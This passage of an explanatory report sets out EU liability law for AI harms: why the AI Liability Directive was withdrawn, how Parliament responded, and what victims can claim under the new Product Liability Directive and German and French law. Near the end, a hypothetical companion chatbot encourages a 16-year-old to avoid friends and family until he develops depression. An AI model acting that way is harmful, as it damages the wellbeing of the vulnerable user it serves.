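She could also sue the provider for negligence under national law, but that claim is much harder. She must prove that the provider breached a duty of care, and the provider holds the training data she would need as evidence. Even if she proves that the data included too few women, she must prove that this lowered her own score. The provider can reply that a system with balanced data might have rejected her too, since even good models make mistakes. She must also prove that the score cost her the job.

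### The same applicant, with the directive

The directive would have most affected the claim against the provider. The table shows who would have had to prove each part of that claim.

| Point in dispute | Without the directive | With the directive | How she could still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider breached a duty | Applicant | Applicant, with disclosed evidence; the provider must disprove a breach if it defies the court's order | Her claim isn't plausible enough for disclosure, or she cannot afford an expert |
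| The breach led to her low score | Applicant | Provider, once she proves the breach and an influence on the score is reasonably likely | The provider shows that she would have scored just as low with better data |
| The low score cost her the job | Applicant | Applicant | A stronger candidate would have beaten her anyway |
| She suffered a loss that the law compensates | Applicant | Applicant | National law does not compensate this kind of loss |

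She would start by asking the provider for its records on the training data. If it refused, she could go to court, but a single rejection email would probably not make her claim plausible. An explanation from the employer under Article 86 would help, as would evidence that the system had rejected other well-qualified women. Many applicants would have neither and could not take their claims any further.

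If the court ordered disclosure, the records might show that women were badly underrepresented in the training data. An expert could then explain why this breached the AI Act's rules on training data, a breach that could trigger the presumption. The provider would have to prove that the poor data did not lower her score, which it could try to do by testing her CV on a corrected system. It could also try to avoid the presumption by arguing that she now had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

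The directive would have added less to her claim against the employer. It would have helped if, as in an example from the Commission's staff, the employer had broken the provider's instructions on the quality of data about applicants. Hacker argued that the presumption would fail if the employer's fault was that nobody checked the rejections. A human check takes place after the system has produced its score, so the employer could easily show that the score would have been the same. The July 2024 wording on monitoring might have helped some applicants get around this problem. An employer that had noticed earlier rejections of women and suspended the system would not have used it to score her.

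Disclosure could also have given her the figures she needed for her discrimination claim, but it is unclear whether she could have requested it for that purpose. Hacker read the disclosure rules as covering claims that do not depend on fault, but Article 1 mentions only fault-based claims. She might have avoided the question by bringing a fault-based claim as well.

Her position would have been even weaker if a recruiter had looked at the score before rejecting her. The employer and the provider could then have argued that the system only gave advice, which would have taken the case outside the directive. She would have had to show that the recruiter made no real assessment.

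### What this means for the October speeches

The directive would have been useful in cases like this one, and Agius Saliba was asking for that help when he urged the Commission to bring it back. But it would not have made AI firms answer for harm "like any manufacturer", as Stanciuc summarised the demand of the Socialists and Greens. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, whereas a claimant under the directive would still have had to prove fault, which the court would have presumed only if the defendant defied an order about evidence.

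The Commission's staff used almost the same phrase in 2024 about the Product Liability Directive, writing that the maker of a general-purpose model is liable under that law "like any other manufacturer". Van Sparrentak's charger comparison also describes strict liability, which the AI Liability Directive left to a later review, so the comparison is not an argument for reviving that directive.

The directive was also not aimed mainly at the large AI developers that the speakers criticised. A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, so people harmed by one could not have used the disclosure rules. They could have relied on the presumption of causation only if they proved a relevant fault and the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

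Kokalari's objection to more regulation also only partly applies to the directive. It would have helped victims rely in court on breaches of the AI Act, which she called a full rulebook, without adding safety duties to that Act. Companies would have faced disclosure requests and probably more lawsuits, so her concern about costs was still relevant. A directive revived on the same terms would apply only to damage that occurs after the deadline for national implementation, so it would not help anyone AI has already harmed.

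## Why was the directive withdrawn, and how did Parliament respond?

The European Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it did not expect Parliament and the national governments to agree on it. Several governments had criticised the proposal in writing, which supports this explanation. But the Commission was also trying to cut regulation at the time, and some MEPs suspected that it had given in to the United States. Parliament had voted overwhelmingly in 2020 to ask for a much tougher law, but by 2025 it was too divided to save the directive. Its internal market committee voted to reject the text in May of that year, and in December its legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

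### Parliament's request in 2020

Parliament adopted Axel Voss's resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). Only 65 members voted against it or abstained, so most of the EPP must have voted for it.

The resolution came with a draft regulation for the Commission to propose. The draft covered claims against operators, the people or companies that control a risk from running an AI system. A company that sends a delivery robot onto the pavement would be an operator, and a company that continuously supplies the robot's data and technical support might be one too. Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car and expected victims to often encounter the operator first.

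The operator of a high-risk system would have had to compensate victims however careful it had been, except in cases of force majeure, such as an earthquake. It would also have needed liability insurance. In return, the draft capped the operator's liability at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that caused a provable financial loss. Each cap applied to the whole accident, so ten people badly injured by one driverless bus would have had to share €2 million. Injured people would have had 30 years to sue.

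Operators of all other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. This rule was also stricter than the Commission's later proposal, which normally required the claimant to prove fault.

The 2020 majority is weaker evidence of support for strict liability than its size suggests. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act. Members described high-risk AI as still rare, so few would have had to defend strict liability to companies that expected to pay for it soon.

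### The wait for the AI Act

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed its milder directive. Parliament's legal affairs committee took the file and made Voss its rapporteur, the member who leads work on a bill. Parliament then suspended its discussions until the EU adopted the AI Act. This made sense because the directive borrowed many of its definitions and duties from the Act, whose text was still changing.

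Work resumed in the second half of 2024, after the Commission's staff updated the proposal. The legal affairs committee discussed it in December and held a hearing on 30 January 2025, where Parliament's researchers presented a study of the proposal. According to Parliament's public file, Voss planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote that February. Parliament was therefore still at an early stage more than two years after the proposal, but much of the delay was deliberate.

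### The governments' objections

National governments had meanwhile sent the Council their written comments, which it published in October 2024. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes how France led the opposition. The French government had repeatedly asked why the EU needed the directive when national liability law already existed. In its written comments, it concluded that the proposal "does not seem justified" and could cause more problems than it solved. The Belgian, Czech and Austrian governments also had reservations and thought such a complex text would make the law less certain.

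The Czech government pointed out that no court cases showed a need for new EU legislation. This was a fair challenge, since the proposal rested largely on predictions about what victims would face. However, one would also expect few cases if the Commission was right that the cost and difficulty of proof would stop people from suing.

Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion, according to a questionnaire from Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said they had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence at a preliminary stage. The directive would have required them to change how their civil courts work for the sake of one kind of technology.

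Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic to the directive's aims but also found it too complex. The Dutch proposed workshops on concrete cases to find out how it would work in practice, which suggests that not all governments had decided to reject it.

These comments were a serious obstacle, but they did not defeat the directive. France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria together have a little over a fifth of the EU's population, and blocking a law of this kind by population takes more than 35%. Even with the three more sympathetic critics, they would have fallen short. Italy's vote could have changed that, but the Italian objection Nannini reports was to the disclosure rules, which the Council could have softened or removed. The governments had held only preliminary discussions in a working party, and Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, had expressed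 interest in continuing them.

### The announcement of February 2025

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February and presented it to Parliament the next day. An annex listed the directive among the proposals the Commission intended to withdraw. According to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

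Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that proposals sometimes get stuck for many years and that he seriously doubted there would be progress that year. He also called the list an invitation to debate. Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that the Commission could keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it. His remark about stuck proposals was a little unfair to this one, since lawmakers had set it aside to finish the AI Act first.

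Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake". He said it would leave European start-ups to deal with 27 national systems and would benefit only the largest technology companies. He also blamed industry lobbyists, who in his view saw any liability rule as a threat to their business.

Nannini reports that a LinkedIn post in which Voss made similar criticisms disappeared within 24 hours, and assumes that the EPP's leaders had pressured him. That is possible, but Voss had made much the same criticisms to journalists, and he kept campaigning for the directive afterwards.

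### Why the Commission gave up

The Council's resistance is the best-documented explanation, because governments put their objections in writing four months before the announcement. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), also thought the proposal's prospects had looked poor before the political events of February. But the Commission did not wait to see whether the governments could agree on a simpler text. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing both the directive and a bill on technology patents that Parliament had already backed. The phrase may be accurate in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the Commission stopped seeking an agreement.

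The drive to simplify EU law helps to explain that choice. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, held in the same week as the announcement, von der Leyen had promised to "cut red tape". Virkkunen later said that the Commission had dropped the directive to make Europe more competitive by reducing bureaucracy, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. This differs from the reason in the annex, but the two are compatible, since a Commission that wanted fewer rules had little incentive to spend years persuading France to accept this one.

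Nannini objects that the withdrawal simplified nothing, because it left companies with 27 sets of national rules. That may be a good argument against the decision, but it is not evidence that the Commission had another motive.

Virkkunen's preference for regulations over directives is a less convincing explanation. She gave it in April, when the legal affairs committee questioned her about the withdrawal, and Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs* was unimpressed with her answers. Her point had some merit, and Parliament itself had insisted in 2020 that AI liability rules should take the form of a regulation. But the Commission chose a directive in 2022, knowing that countries would implement it differently. If the form of the law had been the main problem, the Commission would naturally have proposed a regulation instead, and it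 has not done so.

The suspicion of American pressure rests mainly on timing. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation in a speech at the Paris summit on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its programme. Von der Leyen also met Vance at the summit. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the withdrawal to the speech. The Socialist Brando Benifei said that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as from industry.

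The Commission denied that the United States had influenced it. The denial is weak evidence because, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* argued, admitting that it had given in to Washington would have damaged Europe's credibility. Still, a work programme covering every area of EU policy takes longer than a day to prepare, so Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal by itself. Earlier or private pressure could have contributed, but no published document shows that it did.

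The decision seems to have been abrupt. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was defending it in public on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. Nannini takes this as a sign that commissioners who favoured deregulation had prevailed, which fits the simplification explanation well. The timing would also fit a late intervention from outside.

Most likely, opposition in the Council made the directive easy to drop and the simplification agenda gave the Commission a reason to drop it. American pressure would have pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much difference it made, if any.

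### A divided Parliament

Šefčovič's offer meant that Parliament could still try to save the proposal, but its members already disagreed about it before the announcement. On 28 January 2025 the internal market committee, which had to give the legal affairs committee an opinion, held what Agence Europe called a "rather lively" discussion. Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group, who was drafting the opinion, wanted to reject the directive, as did speakers from Renew and the Patriots. The Socialists and the Left supported it.

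Voss defended the directive that day, but said lawmakers should consider dropping it if they could not make it useful to businesses, consumers or governments. He was willing to see the bill fail after a proper attempt to improve it, which makes his anger two weeks later easier to understand.

In the week after the announcement, the coordinators of the internal market committee, who speak for their groups on committee business, decided to keep working on the directive. But members were split, Kroet reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member like Voss, supported the withdrawal. He wanted to focus on the AI Act and reconsider in two years whether the EU needed separate liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green who would ask for a broader law in October 2026, replied that the proposal was meant to protect people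 and small companies, not bully businesses.

In a joint letter to the Commission on 7 April, Voss and Benifei asked for an updated directive. They said negotiators had left important safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. If so, Schwab and Virkkunen were asking victims to wait for the results of the AI Act even though it lacked some protections that the directive was supposed to provide.

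Two days later the legal affairs committee questioned Virkkunen. Voss told her that simplification was a trend but that a single digital market still needed liability rules. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal. Svenja Hahn of Renew and Diego Solier of the ECR supported the withdrawal. Kroet reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Hahn thought product liability and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim. Consumer and civil society groups disagreed, and had written to Virkkunen that week to ask for new rules to fill gaps in the law.

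The internal market committee adopted its opinion on 20 May 2025, rejecting the directive outright by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The coordinators' decision in February had only allowed discussion to continue, whereas in May the whole committee voted on whether it wanted the law.

In an advisory opinion, the internal market committee asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting the directive. But the Commission withdrew the directive before the legal affairs committee or the plenary could vote on it. The internal market committee's 32 to 15 vote therefore remains the clearest measure of what this Parliament thought of the directive, though a committee responsible for business and consumer rules may not have been typical of the whole chamber.

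The vote also made Šefčovič's offer much harder to take up. He had asked for a commitment to serious work on the proposal, and members of one of the two committees most involved had just said, by more than two to one, that they did not want it.

### The formal withdrawal and Wölken's lawsuit

In July 2025 a spokesperson said the Commission was confirming the withdrawal after considering the views of members and governments. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission would draw lessons from the negotiations and keep listening to interested parties. That was vaguer than the February annex, in which the Commission had mentioned a possible new proposal. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, when the Commission published it in the EU's Official Journal.

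Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist MEP, had separately asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal of both the AI directive and the patents bill, partly to find out whether von der Leyen's meeting with Vance had played a role. On 22 July he announced that he was suing the Commission for a lack of transparency, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025). He said the Commission had delayed his requests instead of taking the chance to clear up the rumours.

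The case reached the EU's General Court on 26 September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation*, it concerns access to documents about the patents bill. Wölken argues that the Commission wrongly refused access on the ground that it was still making its decision, when it had already withdrawn the bill. He also says that the Commission failed to identify and keep all the relevant documents.

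Digital Policy Alert lists the case, T-662/25, as still under deliberation. A victory for Wölken could produce evidence about American influence on the patents decision, and perhaps indirectly on the AI decision announced in the same Commission programme, but it would not bring back the AI directive.

### Why Parliament sued over patents but not AI

Parliament could have asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. On 3 December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against it, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). Under the EU treaties, such a case must be brought within about two months of publication, so the committee's decision in effect ruled out a legal challenge.

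The committee voted behind closed doors and did not publish how each member voted. In the other votes taken in the same half-hour, 16 members from the EPP, Renew and the groups to the EPP's right took part. If the same people voted on the lawsuit, at least four of the 20 votes against suing came from Socialists, Greens or the Left. Voss attended the meeting, but the minutes do not show how he voted.

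Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, explains both parts of this majority. Solid centre-right opposition decided the outcome, and progressive members gave up the AI case to avoid harming another lawsuit over the patents bill, which the Commission had dropped at the same time.

The bill concerned patents on technology that manufacturers must use to meet a standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. The Commission proposed it in 2023 to help smaller companies negotiate licences with patent owners such as Nokia and Qualcomm. On 25 November 2025, eight days before the committee's vote on the AI directive, the plenary voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to sue the Commission for withdrawing the bill. The votes in favour came mainly from left-wing groups, according to Genovese (2025) in *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology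 patents*.

The Socialists, Greens and Left have about 233 seats, so they needed roughly a hundred votes from other groups to win. They had an important ally in Marion Walsmann, a German EPP member who had led Parliament's work on the patents bill and drafted the request to sue. Voss was likewise the rapporteur on AI liability, but his group firmly opposed the bill. A plenary vote on a second lawsuit would probably have failed.

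Parliament also had a stronger legal case on the patents bill. In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if it can support its reasons with convincing evidence or arguments. Parliament claims that the Commission had no such grounds for ending the patents procedure and that it ignored Parliament's concerns (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026). Parliament had adopted its position on the bill in February 2024, so it could show the judges that at least one of the two lawmaking institutions had acted on it.

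Parliament could show nothing similar for the AI directive. If it had sued, the Commission could have pointed to the governments' written objections and to the 32 to 15 vote in Parliament's own committee. Frattone had predicted in May that the Court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it properly. Suing over both bills would have given the Commission an easy case to win and a chance to present the patents dispute as part of a general refusal to accept withdrawals. The progressive members' decision not to pursue the AI case was therefore sensible, even for those who wanted the directive.

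The patents case is still pending, and ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision to withdraw SEP* (2026) says a judgment is unlikely before 2027. If Parliament wins, the Commission may have to justify future withdrawals more carefully. The judgment would not revive the AI directive, because Parliament has not challenged the directive's withdrawal.

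### The EPP and Renew before October 2026

The EPP and Renew, except for Voss, therefore already opposed the directive more than a year before the October 2026 debate. Voss had led a majority of 626 votes in 2020, but by the end of 2025 his most visible partner on the issue was a Socialist.

The two groups' spokespeople objected for somewhat different reasons. Schwab's argument in February 2025 was about timing, and his two years run out in February 2027. In principle he could then support a new proposal without contradicting himself, although the AI omnibus has since delayed part of the Act whose effects he wanted to see first. Hahn's objection had no time limit. She thought existing law was sufficient, so before supporting a new proposal she would need to see harm for which that law gives victims no adequate claim.

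## What can a victim claim under the law that applies now?

People injured by an AI system can usually claim compensation under existing law, and the new Product Liability Directive will make their claims easier to prove. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and covers physical injury, psychological illness, damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim under it. In these cases, victims must rely on equality law, data protection law or national rules on fault, which vary widely between countries. Síkela said in October that current law covers only "certain aspects" of liability.

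### Which AI systems the directive covers

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, which the EU wrote with physical goods in mind. The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the matter by including software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention AI systems. According to the recitals, software counts as a product whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet. A free chatbot also counts if a company supplies it in the course of business.

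The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer under the directive, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. The victim can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the general model inside a medical app. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. For the harms it covers, the directive therefore largely solves the problem of companies along the supply chain blaming one another.

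If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This works well for a charger from China, but a chatbot used over the internet may have no importer. If its developer is American and has no representative in the EU, the victim may have to sue the developer directly.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model online is not liable for it, but a company that builds the model into its product is. Supplying software in exchange for personal data normally counts as commercial. The rule is less clear when a company gives a model away to promote its other services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, but isn't certain. That doubt seems justified,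 because the directive treats free supply as commercial when it is part of a business.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim, though their heirs and insurers can take over a claim. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these harms, such as the wages someone loses while recovering from an injury caused by a robot.

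The old directive let people claim for damaged property only above a threshold of €500, which the new directive abolishes. The new directive still excludes property that people use exclusively for work, and it excludes any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. If the AI-controlled charger burns a self-employed photographer's laptop, she can claim for the laptop if she also uses it privately, but not for her clients' photos on it. The European Parliament and Council excluded work data to avoid too many lawsuits. That aim is understandable, but the exclusion is hard on people who work for themselves.

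A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability, and national law cannot cap it. In this respect the directive is tougher than Parliament's 2020 proposal for high-risk AI, which would have limited compensation for each accident.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a long list of warnings does not make a dangerous product safe. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse, whether it can keep learning after its release, and relevant safety rules, such as those on cybersecurity.

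Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. An AI developer therefore cannot escape a claim simply by saying that nobody foresaw what the system did.

An AI system is not defective just because it makes a mistake. A system that detects tumours will miss some even if it is safer than the average radiologist, and courts will have to decide how many misses the public must accept. The release of a better version also does not prove that the old one was defective. Developers replace their models so often that victims would otherwise have an easy argument in almost every case.

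### How the claimant proves her case

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can make it present complex evidence in an understandable form. This partly answers Hacker's objection that claimants under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would often have to pay an expert to interpret technical records. But a victim can use these rules only after she sues, whereas the withdrawn directive would have let her seek evidence first. She can now get evidence before suing only if national law allows it.

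If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

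Many AI failures are less obvious than an exploding bottle. The directive has a further rule for claimants who would still face excessive difficulties in proving their case after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. Such a claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The European Parliament and Council named machine learning as one source of such complexity, and added that the claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

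The company can rebut all of these presumptions, so the directive doesn't fully reverse the burden of proof. It is still better for an injured person than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, under which she would normally have had to prove fault. Someone physically injured by a defective AI product would probably gain little if that directive were revived, apart from earlier access to evidence.

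### The company's defences and the time limits

The company is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, a defence that matters most for harm during testing. It can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under its control. A developer keeps control for as long as it can update the product, so most AI companies will remain responsible for defects that arise in their systems after release.

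A more promising defence for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. Developers may argue that nobody could have predicted a particular output from a model with billions of parameters. The victim can reply that experts already knew such models produce dangerous outputs. Courts will have to decide whether knowledge of that general risk is enough to defeat the defence. If they read the defence broadly, victims would again face much of the difficulty that strict liability is supposed to remove.

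Member states can partly decide this question for themselves. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Germany and eight other countries as keeping the defence. Finland's draft law did not include it.

If a hacker exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the company still owes the victim full compensation. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update.

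The victim has three years to sue from when she knows, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right normally expires ten years after the company put the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

### Products marketed before 9 December 2026

Which directive applies depends on when the company first supplied the product in the EU, not on when the harm occurred. The new directive's original text covered products marketed "after" 9 December, and the old directive still covered those marketed "before" that date, so neither covered a product marketed on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap by changing the new directive's date to 8 December, and the EU published the correction in May 2026.

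Products already on the market when the new directive begins to apply will stay under the 1985 rules. At first, this will include most of the AI systems in use during the October debate. The 1985 rules offer victims strict liability but none of the new directive's help with proof. Victims of older AI software may first have to persuade a court that software is a product at all.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product within the new rules. Under the directive's recitals, continuous learning by an AI system can have the same effect. The directive's general test treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. A security patch would not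 normally qualify. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might, though the developer could argue that it had planned for such upgrades from the start.

### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. France had only got as far as an interministerial working group.

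Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, bringing the number of countries that are ready to at least four. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament on 23 October and consulted on it until 12 November, but on 4 December there was still no government bill.

A victim in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on the new directive against a private company. National law based on the 1985 directive continues to apply, and judges must interpret it in line with the new one as far as they can. They may be able to treat software as a product, but they probably could not create a detailed disclosure procedure. If the victim loses compensation because of the delay, she may be able to sue the state instead.

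National laws will also differ, even though the directive generally forbids states from offering more or less protection. For medicines, Hungary's law, adopted in December 2025, limits the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Germany's bill kept that defence except for genetic engineering products, and allowed compensation for pain and suffering under the country's general rules.

Countries also differ on the rules of proof. Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits such orders to how companies present existing evidence and does not allow fines for disobeying them. Finland and Sweden have also used less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability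 Directive* (2026) warns that the differences could encourage claimants to seek out the most favourable court.

### What the AI Act gives a victim

The AI Act gives victims a way to complain but no general right to compensation. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. If the authority finds that a system is dangerous, it can order the company to fix the system or take it off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

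A complaint may still help her indirectly. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider a recall or other safety intervention, although an intervention alone does not create a presumption of defect. A complaint is also much cheaper than a lawsuit. Its value depends on whether the authority investigates, and Jahangir noted in October that people were questioning whether regulators had enough resources to enforce the Act.

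The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The AI omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The omnibus also gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way.

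The bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the high-risk duties have been delayed. The delay affects compensation as well as safety. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but a claimant cannot rely on a breach of a duty that does not yet apply. Even after the new dates, many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their developers significantly change the design.

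### National law in Germany and France

Victims whose harm falls outside the directive usually have to rely on national fault-based law, and victims it covers can use national law as well. The results can vary considerably between countries, as they do between Germany and France.

Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects a list of interests, including life, health, freedom and property. Someone who negligently harms one of these must pay compensation. Money is not on the list, so a person who suffers only a financial loss normally has no claim unless the defendant acted intentionally and immorally, or broke a law designed to protect people like the claimant from that loss. Parts of the AI Act might count as such laws, but courts would have to decide this provision by provision.

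German courts have required claimants to prove less. In a 1968 case, a farmer had lost more than 4,000 hens after a vet vaccinated them against fowl pest with a contaminated vaccine. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that once a claimant has proved that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. A German company can rely on this rule if defective AI software destroys its property, even though it cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive.

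French law starts from a broader principle. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair that damage, and the article does not list the interests it protects. A purely financial loss qualifies if it is certain and results directly from the fault. French courts also compensate people for a lost chance, so a rejected applicant might recover part of a salary without proving that she would have got the job.

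France also holds a person strictly liable for harm caused by a thing under their control. The country's highest court confirmed this rule in 1930 in the case of a lorry that injured a girl. The rule would probably cover a delivery robot that runs someone over. It is doubtful that it covers harm caused by software alone, because the rule grew out of accidents with physical objects and several companies may share control of an AI system.

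French judges can also order measures to secure evidence before a lawsuit begins if the applicant has a legitimate reason. German law has no equally broad procedure. The French government's opposition to the AI Liability Directive is easier to understand given that French law already offered some of what the Commission was proposing, but that argument does not hold for victims in Germany. French law does not give victims everything they need either, because they must normally still prove fault, and the opacity of AI systems makes this as difficult in France as in Germany.

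### Four harms compared

The table shows how these laws apply to four kinds of harm, assuming the company marketed its product on or after 9 December 2026 in a country that has transposed the directive.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | German fault law | French fault law | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty AI medical device | Yes, without proof of fault | Yes; the manufacturer must disprove fault once the patient proves a defect and the harm it caused | Yes, if the patient proves fault | Possibly against the doctor or hospital |
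| Psychological harm from a chatbot | Probably, if it is a recognised illness | Yes for illness, seldom for distress | Yes, including distress, if the victim proves fault | Data protection law, if the company misused personal data |
| Discriminatory rejection by a hiring system | No | Difficult against the developer | Possible, including for a lost chance | Equality law against the employer; data protection law |
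| A company's purely financial loss | No | Usually no | Yes, if the company proves fault and a direct loss | Contract, if there is one |

### An injury from a medical device

If an insulin pump's AI system gives a diabetic patient ten times the right dose and she falls into a coma, she has one of the strongest possible claims under the new directive. The pump is a product, her injury is covered, and a dose that large looks like an obvious malfunction. The directive also states that the public may expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. If courts have already found other pumps from the same series defective, she may not have to prove that hers was.

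The new German rules treat the software the same whether it runs on the pump or in the cloud, according to a presentation on the government's bill by the medical technology association BVMed (2026). The postponed AI Act duties matter less here, because medical devices already have to meet their own EU safety rules and the patient can rely on a breach of those instead.

A patient would have a harder case if an AI system missed her tumour. She would have to show that the system was less safe than the public could expect, perhaps because it missed far more tumours than its manufacturer had stated. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed her outcome. The manufacturer may blame the doctor who accepted the result, but a doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the system was defective. The withdrawn directive would probably not have helped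 her, because the doctor made the final decision.

### Psychological harm from a chatbot

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for months. It encourages him to avoid his friends and family, and he develops severe depression. The new directive expressly includes damage to psychological health, but only if it is medically recognised. The recitals describe a medically certified condition that affects the person's general state of health and could require therapy. Depression can meet this test, unlike ordinary distress.

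The developer may argue that its chatbot only provided information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar distinction in 2021, under the old law. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, rather than a few minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

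The boy can answer that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper with its fixed text, is software that composes each reply as it runs. According to the recitals, software can cause damage through its execution. His complaint is about how the system behaved over several months rather than about one false statement. This seems the better reading, but no court has confirmed it under the new directive.

Causation may be the harder problem. The developer can blame bullying, family trouble or an earlier illness, and courts have few similar cases from which to conclude that chatbots typically cause depression. The boy would probably have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases and show that the chatbot was a likely cause. His age helps in one respect, because the court must consider how children foreseeably use a product.

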